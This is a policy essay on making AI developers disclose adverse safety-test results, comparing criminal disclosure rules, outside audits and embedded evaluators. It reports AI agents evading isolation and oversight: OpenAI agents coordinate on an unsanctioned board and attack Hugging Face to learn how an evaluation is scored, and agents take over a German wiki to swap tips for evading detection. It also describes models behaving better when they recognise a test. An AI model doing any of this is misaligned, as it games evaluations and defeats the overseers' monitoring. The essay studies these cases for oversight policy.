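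The threshold for disclosing a result should be lower than the threshold for acting on it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends this for a government-led AI project, where staff would have to report a capability before the risk became unacceptable. For example, a company that would delay a release if its model doubled novices' success at a dangerous task might have to report a 25% increase. Otherwise a regulator would hear of the problem only when it was serious enough to delay the release.

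A low threshold could produce many reports. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous requirements may discourage people from reporting or swamp the system with poor data. Comparing each result with the developer's exact claim could limit the volume. A company that says its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests would have nothing to report if the model complied with one request in 200, but it would have to report a refusal rate of 93% on a new set of 1,000 requests. If the company had said that the model always refuses, even one failure would count, so the duty would encourage companies to word their claims carefully.

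### Records and the list of unreported tests

Under a rule like the English one on recording and keeping evidence, a developer would have to log every run of a test that bears on a safety claim, with the checkpoint, settings, harness, number of items and scores, and keep the individual answers. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023) that aggregate scores and lack of access to the results behind them limit what anyone can learn. For example, if requests about one kind of weapon made up a tenth of a test, a model could refuse only 60% of them and still have an overall refusal rate of 95%, provided it refused nearly all the others.

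The developer should also keep the tested model. Cen and colleagues point out that once a company has updated or retired a model, it may be impossible to examine the version that caused a dispute. Storing another copy of the weights costs little, though the company must also protect it from theft.

A disclosure duty would have to treat losing records as a violation in itself. If losing them were a violation only when done in bad faith, as it is when American police lose evidence, developers would have an incentive to keep poor records, because honest carelessness would go unpunished.

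A developer could also publish its own version of the English schedule of unused material, listing tests that bear on its claims but do not appear in its model report. An entry might read "novice study, 200 participants, finished in March". A regulator would then know what to ask for, while a competitor or a terrorist would learn little of use. The list should include tests that the company stopped early, because otherwise it could keep bad results off the list by abandoning any study that was going badly.

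No American frontier AI law requires a list of unreported tests. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have made developers publish their model-report summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims easier to check, but those summaries would have covered only risk assessments done under the company's own safety framework. A list of unreported tests would also share the main weakness of the police schedule, because outsiders can't easily notice a missing entry.

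### A duty to look for bad news

A company could avoid adverse results by not running the tests most likely to produce them. English investigators must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect. By the same standard, a developer claiming that its model doesn't help novices would test it under conditions in which help is likely to show up. Participants might have a version of the model that does not refuse requests, along with good tools and enough time to learn how to use them.

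Safety engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Good practice is to search for "counter-evidence" that would defeat the argument. AI developers that already write such arguments could publish the counter-evidence alongside them, with their reasons for rejecting it.

Lawmakers have been slower to require developers to look for adverse results. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in *Under the radar* (2024) that policy proposals let companies choose which evaluations to conduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues that California's SB 53 would let a company announce that it does essentially nothing to assess catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Anthropic's plan for compulsory tests in four categories would prevent that. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would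 also have prevented it, by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

Even with such minimums, someone would have to decide which further tests were reasonable, and that decision need not follow industry practice. In a 1932 American case, judges held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios. Tugs did not generally carry radios, but one cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer might be at fault for skipping a $200,000 study before releasing a model to 100 million people, even if no competitor had run one.

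### Who decides, and for how long

The people who decide whether to release a model have the most to lose from a result that might delay it, so they are badly placed to decide whether to disclose that result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a partial safeguard at Anthropic. Under the policy it examined, after the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided to deploy a model, they had to share the underlying capability report and any internal and external feedback with the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A researcher's objection could therefore reach people who had not made the decision, which is valuable, but those people are still inside the company or close to it.

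A developer could appoint a disclosure officer, as English police do. The officer would have access to every test log, receive no bonus that depends on the launch date, and certify that the list of tests was complete. A named person who must sign will probably ask more questions than a committee that receives a summary.

The law would also have to say when a company knows about a result. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer "discovers" it, but the Act doesn't define that word, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to define it themselves. A company might define discovery as confirmation by a senior committee, which could take weeks. The US Supreme Court closed a similar loophole for prosecutors in *Giglio*, and a disclosure duty could likewise treat a developer as knowing whatever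 its testing staff know.

A developer's old results can become important later, just as a prosecutor's unused material can once the defence sets out its case. Suppose testers saw a model pause oddly before certain tasks and thought nothing of it. If another company later found that its own model paused the same way when it recognised a test, the old logs would matter. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a proposed clearing house for known flaws, partly because a flaw in one system often appears in others. A notice from such a body could oblige developers to search their records again. H.R. 9477 would require developers to file follow-up reports as material information became available, but only about something they had already reported.

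### What should happen to a developer that hides a result

Courts can quash a conviction when prosecutors withhold important evidence. The closest equivalent for a developer that withholds adverse results would be a requirement to publicly withdraw the claim those results undermine and reconsider any decision that depended on it, including the decision to release the model.

Existing American laws rely on fines instead. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The July FRONTIER text capped fines at $1 million per violation but counted each day separately, so hiding a result for six months could have cost about $180 million. A daily fine gives a company that has already broken the rule a reason to disclose the result. Under H.R.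 9477, officials would also consider the company's culpability and its good-faith efforts to comply, which would help them distinguish a clerical mistake from a cover-up.

Disclosure may still change nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk, even one it has found in a model already in use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Officials could use that power to act on an adverse result that a developer disclosed, instead of having to rely on the developer, its customers or the courts to respond.

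### Three studies, one left out

A hypothetical developer states in its model report that a new model gives novices no help with a dangerous laboratory task. It has run three studies, each comparing 100 novices who used the model with 100 who had only ordinary internet access. In two of the studies, ten people in each group succeeded. In the other, 18 succeeded with the model and nine without it. The report describes only the two studies that found no difference.

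The developer can reasonably argue that the omitted result was noise. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% to 10% of the time, depending on the statistical test, and researchers usually want a figure below 5%. Combining all three studies gives 38 successes out of 300 with the model and 29 out of 300 without it. The gap shrinks to three percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

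However, the combined figures are also consistent with a true increase of about eight points, and a single study of this size would detect a real doubling from 9% to 18% less than half the time. The developer could fairly say it found no clear evidence of help, but the data don't support a claim of "no help." The omitted study would matter even more if it had given people a week with the model while the others gave them only an afternoon. Combining the three would then hide the finding most relevant to a determined attacker.

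A California-style report might not reveal any of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes the law as covering assessments "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework". The developer would have to summarise the omitted study's result if the study was part of that framework's testing programme and the task was dangerous enough to fall under the law. If a research team had run the study as a side project, the developer could argue that the duty did not apply. Even a compliant summary might say only, and accurately, that three studies found no statistically significant effect. Few readers would guess that the success rate had doubled in one of them.

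California could also argue that "no help" was a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The developer would reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and the combined figures would help its defence.

Under the English test, the developer would have to disclose the omitted study, because a doubled success rate could plainly undermine a claim that the model gives no help. The developer could publish its combined analysis next to the result and argue that the effect was not real.

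The American test is whether there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the outcome. The nearest equivalent to a verdict here is a regulator's or safety board's decision to accept the release. Since two studies found no difference and the combined result was weak, a board might well have accepted the release anyway, so the developer could probably keep the study to itself. The answer would change if the board had a rule of adding safeguards whenever any study showed a doubling. It might also change if the developer was hiding other evidence that pointed the same way, because *Kyles* requires judges to consider withheld items together.

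H.R. 9477 probably wouldn't require the developer to report the study either. Its seven-day reporting period starts when the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that the model has a dangerous capability, and these results don't settle whether the model has one.

The English test suits AI better because it separates disclosing a result from deciding what the result means. The American test leaves both to a developer that already believes its model is safe. But the English test's low threshold will bring false alarms. If a company ran 200 studies of abilities that its model didn't have, about ten would look statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. Readers could interpret those ten only if they knew about the other 190, which is another reason to require a list of every relevant test.

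### Where the comparison with criminal law fails

The most serious objection is that a developer may be more like a defendant than a prosecutor. Prosecutors must disclose evidence against their own case because the state is trying to take away someone's liberty. A defendant may stay silent, and most companies can sell a product without first proving it is safe. On this view, a disclosure duty makes a company incriminate itself.

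Supporters of a duty reply that the developer is the one making the claim, and that its decision to release a model exposes other people to the risk. American courts have also long held that the constitutional right against self-incrimination does not protect corporations. H.R. 9477 would still give them some protection by limiting the use of reports in lawsuits. The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a frontier model should be presumed safe until others show it is dangerous will find the comparison with prosecutors unconvincing. The EU's Code of Practice takes the opposite approach by requiring signatories to justify why their models' risks are acceptable.

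A more practical problem is that there is no opposing lawyer. A defence lawyer reads the prosecution's schedule closely because a client may go to prison, whereas the people a model might harm are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware of it. Regulators, researchers, journalists and rival companies could read some of the disclosures, but few of them could match a developer's resources. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2024, while a single Amazon investment in Anthropic was $4 billion. Without funding for people to examine the disclosures, a duty to disclose might produce long lists that nobody reads.

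A judge can also order prosecutors to hand over a disputed item. SB 53 gives no official a comparable role, but legislators could create one. H.R. 9477 would let the Commerce Department inspect a developer's records, issue subpoenas and order the developer to produce material it had left out. A trial judge hears from both sides before ruling, but a regulator with these powers would usually hear only the developer argue about what a test meant.

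Criminal disclosure also works towards a trial date, whereas AI companies test continually and may change a model several times while staff are still analysing results from an earlier version. Fixed dates would solve much of this. A developer could report everything relevant at release and every six months afterwards, and the most serious findings within days. Some results would still be out of date when reported, and officials would have to judge whether a fault in an earlier version still mattered.

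Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, such as a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. By analogy with public interest immunity in criminal cases, a developer could give the details to a regulator and publish only the fact that the result exists. Developers would have stronger grounds for withholding more than is withheld in a criminal case, because publication would reveal a dangerous method to everyone, while disclosure in court would usually reveal a secret only to one defendant and his lawyers.

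The hardest difference to remove is that safety claims are much vaguer than criminal charges. The law defines what prosecutors must prove for theft, so it is clear which evidence weakens their case, but nobody has defined what a company must prove when it calls a model "our most aligned yet". A disclosure duty might even encourage companies to switch to such vague claims, because few results could clearly contradict them.

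Legislators could require every frontier developer to answer a few specific questions, such as how much its model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, and under what conditions. Developers would have to disclose any results that undermine those answers, whatever they claimed in their marketing. This should work reasonably well for capabilities that researchers can measure in a controlled study. It would be much harder to apply to claims that a model is honest or will accept human control, because researchers don't yet agree on which tests would show that such a claim is false.

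## The case that outsiders must check the developer's results

A disclosure duty applies only to tests that a developer ran and recorded. A company that never gave novices enough time to learn how to use a model may have no adverse result to disclose, however honest its staff are. Supporters of outside checks therefore want someone else to test the model, see the developer's records, or do both. Outside testing can produce adverse results that the developer never looked for, and access to the records can reveal results that it found and left out.

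In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that although the company's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Brittney Ball highlights Amodei's concession in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), and argues that a company's account of its own incidents is incomplete even when nobody lies, because someone the company employs decides where the account stops.

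Researchers were already arguing for outside checks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, focuses mainly on people who have no contract with the developer, such as academics and users who find a flaw by chance. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a way to pass each report to other companies whose models might share the flaw.

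*Frontier AI Auditing* explains why publishing more would not be enough. Many details of a model's safeguards should stay confidential, and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. Readers of public reports can also rarely tell exactly how the developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad finding. The paper proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. They would choose their own measures of safety instead of confirming the ones the company had picked. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI and so have an interest in creating demand for audits, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

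*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that much of the risk now comes from how developers use models internally. An outsider who can only send questions to a model can't tell whether anybody reads the alerts when that model misbehaves on the developer's own computers.

### What each kind of check can catch

The hypothetical developer discussed earlier ran three studies of whether its model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task, and left out of its report the one in which the novices' success rate doubled. Whether an outsider would discover the omission depends on the kind of check.

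Most outside evaluators have tested models by sending requests over the internet and studying the replies. An evaluator could run a new novice study this way and might find the same effect without relying on the developer's results. Outsiders also bring specialised knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a model, as NPR reported. But the evaluator would not learn that the omitted study existed, and repeating it would take far longer than the four business days SecureBio got with GPT-6 Astra.

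An evaluator reviewing a risk report reads the developer's argument, asks for the supporting material and judges whether the conclusion follows. A good evaluator would notice if the two published studies had given people only an afternoon with the model. But the evaluator would discover the third study only by asking whether there were others and getting a truthful answer.

A compliance audit, which Illinois will require every year from 2028, compares what the developer did with what it promised. If the developer's safety framework called for a study, the auditor should notice that the result is missing from the model report, but the auditor might never learn of a study that a research team ran as a side project.

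Developers also write the commitments against which they are checked. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls the framework weaker than the policy and says it contains nothing binding about the internal use of models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. An auditor who checked only the framework could truthfully report full compliance even if the company departed from its main safety policy.

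An embedded assessment has the best chance of finding the third study. Evaluators who work in the developer's offices can read internal documents, attend meetings and talk to the person who ran the study. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that staff may informally tell evaluators things they haven't raised with management. Evaluators can also compare what the company tells them with what they see.

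Having outsiders work on company laptops in company rooms partly addresses the worry that deep access will let them leak secrets, because the developer doesn't have to send sensitive material or passwords over the internet. They will still leave knowing what they learned, including things they overheard.

Government testers also often work through an external interface, and when they do, they can miss the same things as any other outside tester. But they can have legal powers that no private evaluator has. The European Commission, for example, can compel a developer to hand over documents. However, the troubles of the US government's testing body in 2026 show how quickly a shift in political attitudes can disable a government tester.

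| Form of check | What outsiders work from | Adverse results it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test through an external interface | The model's replies | Dangerous abilities or bad behaviour that the developer's tests missed | Results the developer left out; failures of internal practice |
| Review of a risk report | The developer's argument, some internal evidence, answers to questions | Weak reasoning; claims that the evidence doesn't support | Evidence that nobody mentions to the reviewer |
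| Compliance audit | The developer's promises and its records | Required tests that it skipped or didn't report | Weak tests that the rules allow; work outside the framework |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, staff and documents | Omitted results; safeguards that fail in practice | Whatever nobody recorded or the company walls off |
| Government testing | The model, plus any records the law lets officials demand | Much the same as private tests; omitted results where officials can compel answers | Whatever officials lack the staff or the will to look for |

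None of these checks can yet rule out that a determined developer is hiding the third study. *Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company, but according to the paper, the top two levels are neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. Today's outside checks are therefore mainly useful against carelessness, wishful thinking and selective reporting by companies that broadly cooperate.

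### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can do when a company cooperates. The first review covered a 2025 report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full report without redactions, a draft critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming assumptions that METR's conclusion was likely to depend on. METR could not publish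 the answers, so on those points readers had to trust METR, which in turn had to trust Anthropic.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its thinking on complex tasks, because people could read the reasoning the model writes out as it works. METR replied that a model might act on a simple bad motive, almost by instinct, without writing it down. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given how limited the model was.

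METR's review also led Anthropic to correct its report. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. Anthropic dealt with many of these before publication, so the final version listed 12 issues, including some new ones, and three of the 12 were significant. A disclosure duty would not have produced those corrections, since most concerned how Anthropic had argued from its evidence.

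METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March and again agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's main doubt was whether Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour were sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they might have missed more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

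### The survey of 16 employees

METR's most revealing review covered a different claim about Opus 4.6, that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

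METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. Employees were also told that the survey would be used to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a label above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people towards lower answers.

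Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic disclosed the five answers and the follow-up in the model's system card, but not that one of the five never directly said the model fell short. METR learned this from correspondence. Anthropic believed that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR judged the published statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

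The error was small, but no reader of the report could have found it. A disclosure duty might not have revealed it either. Staff who sincerely thought a colleague had misread the question would probably not have seen anything to disclose, even if the rule made no exception for sincere mistakes. METR found the error because it could ask how Anthropic got from the raw answers to the published sentence. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't check whether Anthropic had pressed people to change their minds, though it had no reason to think so.

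METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish this. METR relied heavily on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which there were no credible reports of it automating risky research. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Evidence from public use is not available before release, so a review of the same report before the launch might have gone against Anthropic while the company could still delay the model.

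Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, but it didn't use the veto and redacted nothing. METR says it wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. According to thezvi, METR questioned Anthropic's methods again in the autumn but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR has endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion in every review, so a sceptic could say that the reviews have changed nothing important. METR may have agreed because Anthropic was right. An evaluator that hoped for another invitation might also avoid a damning verdict, but METR's criticisms were specific and unflattering enough to make that a weak explanation. The arrangement will face a harder test when a reviewer concludes that a model is dangerous and the company still holds a veto.

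### Six days at OpenAI

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated a much more serious event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They worked at OpenAI's offices, where they read transcripts of what the agents had done and asked staff how the company had assembled the data.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Guarding the answers better would do little to stop agents with that motive. Amodei, who runs a rival company, cited the investigation when describing how the agents behaved, and named the incident as one of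 two things that convinced him AI development must slow down.

The investigators' access had serious limits. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. There were so many transcripts that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the parties first planned two days on site, but the investigation took six, spread over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had only the incomplete set.

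METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted some nonpublic information. The evaluators said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsh experience would deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Their candid admission shows how a voluntary system can influence a report without anyone ordering a change.

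Before the investigation at OpenAI, only one other embedded assessment of a frontier developer had taken place. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

Outsiders have also discovered a major incident without any inside access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used the site to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. OpenAI had not told the public, but researchers were later able to discover the episode because the agents had left their messages on a public website. This supports Longpre and colleagues' case for protecting people who look for faults uninvited, though such protection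 would not help with misbehaviour that stays on a company's own computers.

### Evaluators as guests

All the private evaluators described so far needed the developer's permission to enter, and developers have granted less access than they promised. In September, Amodei offered evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and Anthropic could not black out findings merely because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators would be able to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. OpenAI soon made a similar commitment.

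As late as October 5, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by October 8. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

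The companies' main fear was that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposed safeguard was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. That might protect secrets, but few employees will criticise their managers to an outsider while a colleague listens, and candid conversation is one of the main benefits of working on site. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. So few organisations are qualified that this could leave some developers without a suitable evaluator.

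A waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would do less damage. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He attributes this less to bad faith than to the drawbacks for the company, since even one with nothing scandalous to hide has intellectual property to protect. That seems a fair reading of the negotiations, but it suggests that access will keep shrinking wherever it is inconvenient unless something other than the developer's goodwill protects it.

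The developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first permanent embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consulting company Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture had announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring the Claude models to business customers. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical, and the firm may well do rigorous work. Still, a harsh report could embarrass a business partner of its parent company, and readers of a favourable report should know that.

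*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the type of access they had to the model. Without those facts, a reader can't tell a three-week inspection by an independent team from a two-day visit by a supplier.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September that set minimum conditions for outside evaluation. They wanted evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. Protection from retaliation would be hard to enforce by contract, because a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back hasn't obviously retaliated.

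Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, values outside evaluators but worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people talk about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. An accountant can check a company's revenue because everyone agrees on what revenue is. But AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers haven't settled on a way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

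If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, an auditor can't certify that it is, and trying to do so may reassure people who should stay worried. But the outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI did useful work without solving that problem. They checked whether a published sentence matched the survey answers behind it, and what a group of agents had done. Existing methods are good enough to begin checking the narrower question of whether a developer has reported its own results fairly.

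### What pollution auditors did in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year, and each plant picked and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

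Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians later repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of these plants, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were close to worthless. They showed 7% of plants breaking the limit for particulates, tiny particles that damage the lungs, while the researchers' own measurements showed 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

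Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear an honest report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses. It also concerned a quantity that a technician can measure again the next day, whereas an AI evaluator's verdict on a model's honesty is much harder to check. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results, as some of Gujarat's auditors evidently did, and one evaluator, METR, takes no fee from the companies.

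The incentive does carry over. A plant that didn't like its auditor could hire another the next year, and an AI company can do the same. Illinois's yearly audit will still let the developer choose the firm. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have let the largest developers choose only among organisations with a government licence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several protections, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms and can bar them from auditing public companies. That body could send a second team to redo part of an evaluation, the equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements.

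Developers could still fund the outside checks. National banks in the United States pay fees that fund their federal supervisor, but they can't choose or dismiss their examiners. Amodei cites bank supervision as the model for embedded evaluators. The comparison is apt for access but overstates the evaluators' power, because bank examiners have a legal right to be in the bank.

### From invitation to requirement

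*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and complying with the federal law would not shield a company from lawsuits. Anthropic says it has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

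When outside checks are voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in risks embarrassing findings and evidence that others could use against it in court, and it can avoid both by refusing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this could discourage the more responsible developers. A law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators would solve this problem, because none would be at a disadvantage for doing so.

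The paper also describes a serious programme, in which evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. Unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the system matured, the most serious would go to a government body. The existing pilots fall well short of this because they used few people for short periods and covered a small part of what each company does.

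Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they have enough force. The major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a law that requires testing might change very little. He also can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Embedded evaluators are part of the answer, because gaming a report is harder when someone inside the company can compare it with the records. The rest depends on what happens after a bad finding, since even an evaluator with perfect access would be little help without someone to report it to.

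*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. It therefore proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. An annual audit like Illinois's could go out of date before the developer has to publish the summary, which is due 30 days after the auditor signs the audit.

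### How to find out whether outside checks work

Nobody yet knows what share of missing adverse results outsiders would find. The known cases, such as the survey answer and the German wiki, show that outsiders find some, but they can't show how many outsiders miss because they include only the results that were found.

An experiment could measure how much access helps outside evaluators find omitted results. Developers could prepare 20 draft model reports and leave one real adverse result out of each. Some evaluators would get only the report and the right to ask questions, while others would also get access to the company's records and staff. None would know what was missing. If the evaluators with access found 12 of the 20 omissions, their true success rate would probably lie between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to distinguish them from a group that found two.

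Developers and regulators could also repeat the Gujarat design by assigning evaluators at random to some assessments and letting developers choose them for others. If the evaluators that developers chose reported markedly fewer problems, the case for taking that choice away from developers would be very strong. Because there are few frontier developers, the trial would have to compare individual assessments instead of companies, and it would need several years to produce a clear answer.

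Simple random inspection could begin sooner. An evaluator who picks 300 test logs at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of them. The evaluator could quickly learn whether a developer's summaries match its records. Inspection would not reveal logs that the developer never made or later deleted, so the evaluator would also need an independent record of each test, such as the computing time it used.

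There would be little reason to review only written reports if evaluators with deep access found most of the planted omissions. If they found hardly any, the money would be better spent on making developers keep complete records.

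## How results recorded by the developer go wrong

How far to rely on a developer's own results depends on how often and why they mislead. Companies have tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Some leave risks out of their reports or draw conclusions that their tests can't support. A faulty test can mislead even a careful and honest team, and so can a model that behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested.

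### Choosing which score to publish

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. By early 2025 the ranking was very influential among AI companies, journalists and academics.

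In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the site let some companies enter several unreleased versions of a model under aliases and keep the scores private. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had ten private versions on the main ranking in early 2025. The researchers found no academic laboratory doing this and suspect that only some companies knew it was possible.

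Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to measure how much private testing could help a developer. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. On the site's scale, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of contests. A company that kept the higher score would have gained four places by luck. When the researchers entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, the gap was 38 points and nine models fell between them.

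Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the ranking, so they had a stake in the outcome. But the experiment with identical copies is hard to dispute, because identical copies can't differ in quality. Choosing among different versions is more defensible, since some really are better and engineers normally test several before a release. However, a reader who sees one score can't tell how much of it is improvement and how much is luck.

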